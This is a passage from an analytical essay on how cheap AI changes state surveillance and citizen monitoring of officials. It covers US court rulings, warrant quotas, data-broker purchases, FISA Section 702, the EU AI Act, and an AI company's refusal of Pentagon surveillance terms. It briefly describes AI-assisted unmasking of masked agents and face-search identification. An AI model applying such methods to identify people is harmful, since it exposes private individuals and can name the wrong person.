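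Cheap monitoring therefore expands warnings, travel bans and dismissals more than mass imprisonment. These measures may be enough to prevent a movement from forming, but not always to stop an existing one. In the winter of 2025–26, Iran could identify protesters through their phones, but it still had to shut down the internet and send out its security forces, who killed thousands of people. Enough of them obeyed orders to carry out the crackdown, whereas in Leipzig and Bangladesh too few did.

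### Citizens watching officials

Cheap AI also helps people watch the state. There are far fewer officials than citizens, so the computing needed to watch officials costs almost nothing. In June 2025 the artist Kyle McDonald launched a website that tries to identify Los Angeles police officers by comparing a photo with pictures the city had released under public records law.

Masks make agents harder to identify, and American immigration agents began to wear them routinely in 2025. In August 2025 *Politico* reported that volunteers led by Dominick Skinner, an Irish activist living in the Netherlands, had named at least 20 masked agents. They used AI to fill in the hidden part of a face, then ran the result through a face search engine. An invented face can also lead to the wrong person. After an immigration agent shot dead Renee Good in Minneapolis in January 2026, people asked the chatbot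 Grok to remove the agent's mask from a video still. The resulting picture helped to spread a false name, and strangers accused a local newspaper's publisher of being the agent. Reporters identified the real agent through court records.

Other projects track the equipment. Volunteers on the website DeFlock have mapped tens of thousands of number-plate readers. Reporters and campaigners have also obtained logs of police searches. In May 2025, 404 Media used such logs to show that local officers were searching Flock's network on behalf of immigration authorities, and that a Texas officer had searched it for a woman who had had an abortion. The Electronic Frontier Foundation later analysed more than 12 million searches and found that over 50 agencies had run hundreds of them in connection with protests.

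Language models make it practical to read large archives. When a congressional committee published thousands of pages from the estate of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein in November 2025, two programmers used AI to extract the text and turned his emails into a searchable imitation of an inbox. The Justice Department released over three million more pages in January 2026. At 1,000 tokens a page, a small model could read them all for about $300. But the department chose what to release and what to black out, and more computing power can't recover what it withheld.

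Some of the most effective monitoring needs only a phone. Two weeks after Good's death, federal agents in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti, a nurse. Officials said he had approached the agents with a gun. Bystanders' videos showed him holding a phone, and appeared to show an agent taking a gun from Pretti's waistband before the shots. The Border Patrol commander in charge left the city within days.

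States have responded to these efforts by hiding officials' identities and by going after the people who expose them. In October 2025 Apple removed ICEBlock, an app that let more than a million people report sightings of immigration agents, after the American attorney general demanded its removal. Officials said the app endangered officers, and its developer sued. In February 2026 *The New York Times* reported that the Department of Homeland Security had sent technology companies hundreds of subpoenas to identify the people behind accounts that criticised or tracked immigration agents. A senator has proposed up to five years in prison for publishing an officer's name with intent to obstruct an investigation or an immigration operation.

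In April 2025 a BBC documentary used more than 5,000 images to identify members of Kenya's security forces who had shot protesters outside parliament the year before. Days later, police arrested four Kenyan film-makers, apparently because they suspected them of working on the documentary, though the BBC said they hadn't. Citizen Lab later found commercial spyware on two of the men's phones and concluded that somebody had installed it while the police had the phones.

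### Does it balance out?

Patel, who estimated the cost of watching every American camera, doubts that citizens' use of AI will balance the state's, because the government starts with a monopoly on force. The cases above mostly support him, but the state's advantage comes from its powers to compel and arrest rather than from having more computers. Citizens can already afford to search officers' faces and read millions of pages. However, they can't arrest an officer they identify, and it is harder for them to force a government to hand over its files than for a government to force a phone company to do so.

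Citizens' discoveries have an effect only if somebody with power acts on them, such as a judge, an employer, a newspaper or a worried politician. In Minneapolis the videos embarrassed a government facing an election in November. In Kenya the police arrested film-makers. Cheap monitoring by citizens therefore adds to the checks a country already has and does much less where there are none. It can also harm private people, since tools used to identify a masked agent can just as easily be used to identify a protester, or can point to the wrong person.

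Filming and naming officers puts pressure on the individuals whose cooperation rulers need. An officer who expects strangers to learn his name has a reason to refuse an unlawful order, but one who fears for his family may have a reason to side with his superiors. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. The pressure weakens as software replaces officers, because there are fewer people to film or name.

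Automated systems keep records, and people learned far more about police searches from Flock's logs than they could have by following detectives. Access to such records depends on the law and on officials' willingness to obey it. In November 2025 a Washington State judge ruled that pictures from two towns' Flock cameras were public records that anyone could request, but both towns had already switched their cameras off.

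## If cost no longer holds the state back, what does?

For most of the twentieth century, American police could follow anyone along a public road without a warrant. Few people objected, because a police force could afford to follow only a handful of suspects. No law set this limit, so it disappeared without a repeal when GPS trackers and phone records made following people cheap. Judges, legislators, companies and town councils have since tried to replace it with other limits, some of which also weaken as prices fall.

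### What American courts count as a search

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Police generally need a warrant to search for evidence, and a judge should grant one only for probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. In the 1970s the Supreme Court decided that reading a man's bank records or the list of numbers he had dialled was not a search, because he had already given the information to a company. Applied strictly, this third-party rule would leave emails, photographs and location records unprotected, since companies hold those too.

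The Court began to retreat in 2012 with *United States v. Jones*, the GPS case that Bankston and Soltani wrote about. The majority ruled on the ground that police had physically attached a device to the car, but five justices also thought that four weeks of tracking invaded the driver's privacy. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court required a warrant for a week of a phone's location records, even though the phone company held them. It reasoned partly that following someone for long had been "difficult and costly", so people could reasonably assume that the police weren't doing it to them.

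The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* extended this to short periods. In 2019 an armed man took $195,000 from a credit union in Virginia, and police could not identify him from witnesses or cameras. They obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to list the phones that were near a place at a given time. Google first gave them anonymous records for 19 phones within 150 metres, then records covering a longer period for nine, then the names of three users, including Okello Chatrie, who was later charged with the robbery. Google received 982 such warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In June 2026 six justices ruled that obtaining even two hours of these records is a search.

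Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but not the reasoning. He asked why two hours of digital tracking should invade a man's privacy when an officer could tail him for that long without a warrant. One answer, in Justice Kagan's majority opinion, is that an officer has to decide beforehand whom to follow, whereas police with access to the archive can pick any two hours of anyone's past.

The ruling may not help Chatrie. The Court left open whether his warrant was valid, and the trial judge had already admitted the evidence despite finding the warrant unconstitutional, because the officers had relied on it in good faith. The case also took seven years, long enough for the price of running AI models to fall 128- to 2,200-fold if it drops two- to threefold a year.

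*Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* (Laperruque and Ringrose, 2026) lists issues the Court has yet to decide. One is the use of number-plate readers, drones and face recognition at a protest. These all watch public places, and in 1983 the Court allowed police to track a car with a radio beeper partly because the car stayed on public roads. Another is "reverse" searches, in which police look for everyone who typed a certain phrase into a search engine or an AI assistant. Lower courts must now work out what probable cause means when there is no suspect.

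### A test based on price

Bankston and Soltani wanted a rule that courts could apply without guessing what people expect. They proposed that a new way of tracking someone should count as a search if it costs at most a tenth as much as the old way. They drew on the legal scholar Harry Surden, who argued that high costs act like unwritten rights, and that lawmakers can add legal barriers when practical ones disappear.

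Bankston and Soltani's tenfold rule fits the Court's decisions well. By their figures, a beeper cuts the cost of following a car by less than a factor of three, and the Court allowed it. Four weeks of GPS tracking and the use of phone companies' records both cut the cost by far more than a factor of ten, and the Court required a warrant for phone records four years after they proposed the rule.

It fits short periods of tracking less well. By the same figures, a GPS tracker becomes ten times cheaper than five cars only after about nine hours, so police could track a car for eight hours without a warrant, and perhaps do it again the next day. Kagan rejected a grace period in *Chatrie* for this reason, asking whether officers could request six hours of data and then another six after a short break.

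Gradual change is another difficulty. If three new methods in a row each cost a third as much as the one before, police pay a twenty-seventh of the original price without crossing the line. A court could avoid this by always comparing with officers on foot and in cars. But some methods have no human equivalent, such as tracing where a man went last month when nobody was following him.

The test also counts only the cost of collecting data, so it doesn't cover the change that AI brings, which is cheaper analysis of data already collected, such as old phone records. Extending the test to analysis would make it too broad. Having a model listen to an hour of conversation costs about 4,500 times less than paying an FBI agent to do it, so almost any police use of AI would become a search, including translating a letter that officers had lawfully seized. A low price is also not harmful in itself.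 If two methods reveal the same facts about the same suspect, taxpayers are better off when police use the cheaper one.

### Warrants and quotas

Classifying surveillance as a search protects people only if warrants are hard to get. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2023), in *Search and Seizure Budgets*, cite a newspaper's finding that Utah judges spent less than three minutes on more than half of the search warrants they approved in a year. They propose also limiting each police force to a fixed number of searches and seizures per period. A force could ask for more if crime rose or it showed a real need.

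The imaginary security service from earlier sections shows how falling prices affect the two limits. Suppose for now that judges approve every warrant application, so a warrant is only an expense.

| Yearly cost of watching one person | People watched with no legal limit | With a warrant that takes $2,000 of officials' time | With a warrant that takes $50 | With a quota of 21,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
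| $10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| $1,000 | 21,000 | 21,000 | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| $100 | 521,000 | 21,000 | 521,000 | 21,000 |
| $1 | 10 million | 21,000 | 521,000 | 21,000 |

If warrants are expensive to obtain, their cost protects the half a million protesters however cheap surveillance becomes. But a language model can draft a warrant application in seconds, and once the paperwork costs $50, the protesters lose that protection. A quota on how many people the state may watch works no matter how little surveillance or warrants cost, provided it counts everyone whose records a machine has read, not just the few people it reports.

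Real judges are also supposed to refuse weak applications. A protester in this example has a 1 in 50,000 chance of being a plotter, which is far below probable cause. So the legal standard protects her better than the paperwork does, as long as the judge reads the application.

### Buying the data instead

Police who need a warrant to demand location records can often buy similar ones without one. Phone apps pass their users' movements to advertising companies, and data brokers collect and resell the data. In *Surveillance for Sale*, Resch repeats Laperruque's comparison of this to police who lack a warrant for a flat and pay the landlord $100 for a spare key. According to My Privacy Blog, the FBI's director, Kash Patel, confirmed that the bureau buys commercially available information and said this was consistent with the Constitution.

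*End-Running Warrants* quotes an intelligence agency's view that *Carpenter* doesn't oblige it to get a warrant before buying data, and notes that no court had settled the matter. Tokson (2024), a law professor, argues that such purchases violate the Fourth Amendment, because people don't knowingly give up their privacy by tapping "allow" on a message that rarely mentions resale. *Chatrie* strengthens his case. But Laperruque and Ringrose point out that agencies buy in secret, so hardly anyone can sue. Immigration and Customs Enforcement also argues that the records it buys carry advertising numbers rather than phone numbers, although an agency can often work out whose phone an advertising number belongs to.

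A bill called the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would ban these purchases. The House of Representatives passed it in 2024, but the Senate never voted on it.

### Searching what the state already holds

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies order companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each person. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives the official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025. The legal dispute is over how agencies may analyse what they collect. When a target writes to an American, the agencies get that message too, and the FBI can later search the collection for the American's name without a warrant.

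Supporters say that looking for a particular American in data the government already has is not a new search. *Section 702*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, compares it to the FBI reading a suspect's tax returns, which the government also already has. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* explains the opposing view, that it is a separate search. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), a federal court in New York was the first to require a warrant for it, and that case is on appeal.

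Rules have restrained these searches. The FBI made 119,383 of them in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025, while computing got cheaper. In 2024 Congress wrote the bureau's approval procedures into law. But a count of searches will mean less if one request to a model can cover thousands of people. EPIC (2026), a privacy campaign group, says the government wants to use AI on both this collection and data from brokers. It also says the court overseeing Section 702 recently found significant compliance problems.

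Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lapsed on 12 June 2026, but existing orders let collection continue until 17 March 2027. After that, agencies would generally need an order for each target, with probable cause that the person works for a foreign power (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026). If each application took ten hours, 350,000 targets would take about 1,700 people a full year.

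Congress may well restore the law first. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew it before the new Congress begins, while Senator Ron Wyden is holding out for major reforms, including a warrant requirement. By 18 November negotiators hadn't decided whether to put it in the annual defence bill. Even the reformers' version would protect only Americans, so a person in Nairobi or Delhi who uses an American email service would gain nothing.

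### Europe's ban and its exceptions

The European Union chose to restrict a particular technology. Since February 2025 its AI Act has banned police from using live face recognition in public places, with three exceptions:

- searching for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for missing people
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack
- finding suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

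A country has to pass its own law before its police can use the exceptions. A judge or independent authority must approve each use, though in an emergency officers can start first and apply within 24 hours. The Act also bans building face databases by copying pictures indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras, as Clearview AI does.

The looser rules for recorded footage, which start later than the ban, leave a large gap. Police will need approval to search for a known suspect, but not for a first attempt to identify an unknown one. As searches get faster, the practical difference between a live search and one made an hour later shrinks. The Act doesn't apply to national security.

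Hungary has already tested how firmly such rules bind a government. In March 2025 its parliament passed a law that allowed a ban on Pride marches and let police use face recognition to identify people who attended. Digital rights groups said this would break the AI Act, since joining a banned march is a minor offence. Well over 100,000 people marched in Budapest that June anyway, and the police said they wouldn't fine them. The size of the crowd did at least as much as the Act to protect the marchers. The European Court of Human Rights had even less effect in Russia. It ruled in 2023 that the country had violated Nikolay Glukhin's rights by using face recognition to find him, but Russia had already left the European human rights system.

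### When a supplier refuses

A company can decline to help the state even with something the law permits. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) describes one such refusal, drawing on the court's opinion. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Department of Defense. It loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept bans on using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept. It refused, and on 3 March he declared its products a supply-chain risk, which barred them from the department's systems and from contractors' work for the department.

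The government said that mass surveillance was already illegal, so the ban was unnecessary, and that a private company shouldn't decide how the military uses its tools. Amodei replied for Anthropic that the law hadn't caught up with AI. Agencies can lawfully buy records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations, and AI can assemble these into a picture of anyone's life. Because data brokers sell such records, "lawful" does allow a great deal. But the government's worry about depending on a private company is also reasonable. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel, who sides with Anthropic, said he would probably have turned down the deal in Hegseth's place. He imagined Elon Musk reserving the right to cut off the army's Starlink service in a war that Musk considered unauthorised. Patel objected to the government punishing the company instead of buying elsewhere.

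Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts, because the department had used two legal powers. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), a San Francisco judge found one designation unlawful in August. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, saying the department had "ample support" for seeing a national-security risk in relying on Claude. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review. CCIA, a technology trade association, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves other contractors uncertain.

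OpenAI signed a contract with the department at the height of the dispute. Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, a personal essay by an OpenAI employee, describes an explicit understanding that the department won't use the company's models for mass surveillance of Americans, including by analysing purchased data. For now, OpenAI won't work with the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA. The contract doesn't cover the FBI or the immigration authorities, and it doesn't rule out mass surveillance of foreigners. The employee trusts OpenAI's technical safeguards and its engineers working alongside the military more than the contract's wording.

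He also sees a weakness in relying on models to refuse. If the tax authority replaced its staff with AI agents and its leaders picked political enemies to audit, each agent would see only one ordinary audit. A human auditor who reads the news may notice the pattern.

Patel thinks a company that refuses to help the government with surveillance can only delay it. He expects open-weight models to match the leading models of early 2027 by 2028 at the latest, after which the government can run its own. Refusal wouldn't delay camera monitoring, because his cost estimate for that work uses open models available in 2026. It matters more for work that needs the strongest models, and it can make a secret plan public. But the government can punish a company that refuses, since it controls power-plant permits, competition cases and contracts with the other technology companies that AI developers depend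 on. Patel thinks the remaining barrier is the political expectation that democracies don't conduct mass surveillance. He wants laws against particular abuses, including AI-powered mass surveillance by governments, but fears that a general AI regulator would give officials another way to force companies to cooperate.

### Towns that cancelled their cameras

American towns decide whether to pay for number-plate readers, and dozens have reconsidered since reporters showed how widely other agencies were searching the data. Austin let its contract with Flock, which supplies the readers, run out in June 2025. Evanston, a suburb of Chicago, cancelled that August, after a state audit found that Flock had given federal border agents access to Illinois data in breach of state law. Flock took most of its cameras down, then put them back up, and the city had to order the company to stop and to cover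 the cameras.

Denver's council unanimously rejected a renewal of the city's licence-plate camera contract in May 2025, but the mayor kept the cameras running under free extensions. In 2026 he announced a switch to a rival supplier, Axon. The switch may change who can search the data, but the city will still record drivers' plates.

A town that removes its licence-plate readers protects people who drive only within it, but commuters gain less. Suppose a woman drives to work through five suburbs, and the readers in each have an independent 60% chance of recording her. They record her at least once on 99% of her trips. If one suburb removes its readers, the figure falls to 97%, and it falls to 60% only if four do. Shops and housing estates also run readers, and some give the police access to them.

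### What wider monitoring is good for

People can want these tools without having bad motives. The geofence gave police a lead when they had no others, in a bank robbery in which a gunman forced everyone to the floor. In December 2025 a man shot dead two students at Brown University in Providence. A witness described a car, and police traced it with help from the city's Flock cameras. The government says that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702. Glenn Gerstell, the NSA's former chief lawyer, told Michigan Public (2026) that the provision's lapse was not a horrific risk, but that accepting any avoidable risk was irresponsible.

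Cameras also prevent a modest amount of crime. A 2019 review by Eric Piza and colleagues, covering 40 years of studies, found about 13% less crime where cameras were installed than in comparable places. It found the clearest effect in car parks and no significant effect on violent crime.

Supporters of police camera networks also claim that software is fairer than an officer choosing which cars to stop, according to the Cato Institute (2026), which opposes the networks. Cato replies that the software only replaces human bias with technical mistakes. Still, a machine that checks a million plates and reports three stolen cars may reveal less about the other drivers than an officer who pulls over fifty of them, but only if nobody keeps the million records.

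### Deleting data or restricting its use

Google did more to end geofence searches than any court. In July 2025 it moved its users' location histories from its own servers to their phones, and it now says it can't answer such warrants. Police have turned to substitutes. Criminal Legal News' *Beyond Geofence Warrants* describes court orders for data on every phone that connected to a given mast, and federal purchases of advertising data. Limiting one company's data collection therefore restricts the state only to the extent that it can't get similar data elsewhere.

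Limits on collection and storage remain effective as analysis gets cheaper, because no model can analyse a record that doesn't exist. New Hampshire requires police to delete plate scans within three minutes unless they match a wanted car. If Flock kept each of its twenty billion monthly scans for 30 days, it would hold twenty billion records at any moment. Under New Hampshire's rule, it would hold about 1.4 million. Officers could still stop a stolen car as it passed, but they couldn't look up where a protester drove last week.

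Deleting location data can deprive investigators of evidence, depending on how far back they need to look. Police in Providence found their suspect five days after the shooting, so a one-week limit on keeping data would have preserved the trail, while a three-minute limit would have erased it. In the Virginia robbery, police applied for the location data after 25 days. A limit of about a month would have served both investigations while preventing anyone from reconstructing years of a person's movements.

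Where the state has to keep the data, as with tax records, citizens have to rely on limits on how it is analysed. Those limits depend on every official with access obeying them, and on later governments leaving them in place. In 2025 the American tax authority agreed to share taxpayers' addresses with immigration officials, and it had handed over about 47,000 by the time a judge ordered it to stop in November. The limits are also getting cheaper to break. In 2011 Libya's security service had too few listeners to make use of its recordings, but a cheap AI model could now do the work.

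A government can also repeal a limit on collection. Since 2018, Russia has required phone companies to keep recordings of calls and copies of messages for up to six months. But a government that orders storage to begin starts with an empty archive, whereas one that lifts a restriction on use can immediately search everything collected while the restriction was in force, using better models than existed at the time.
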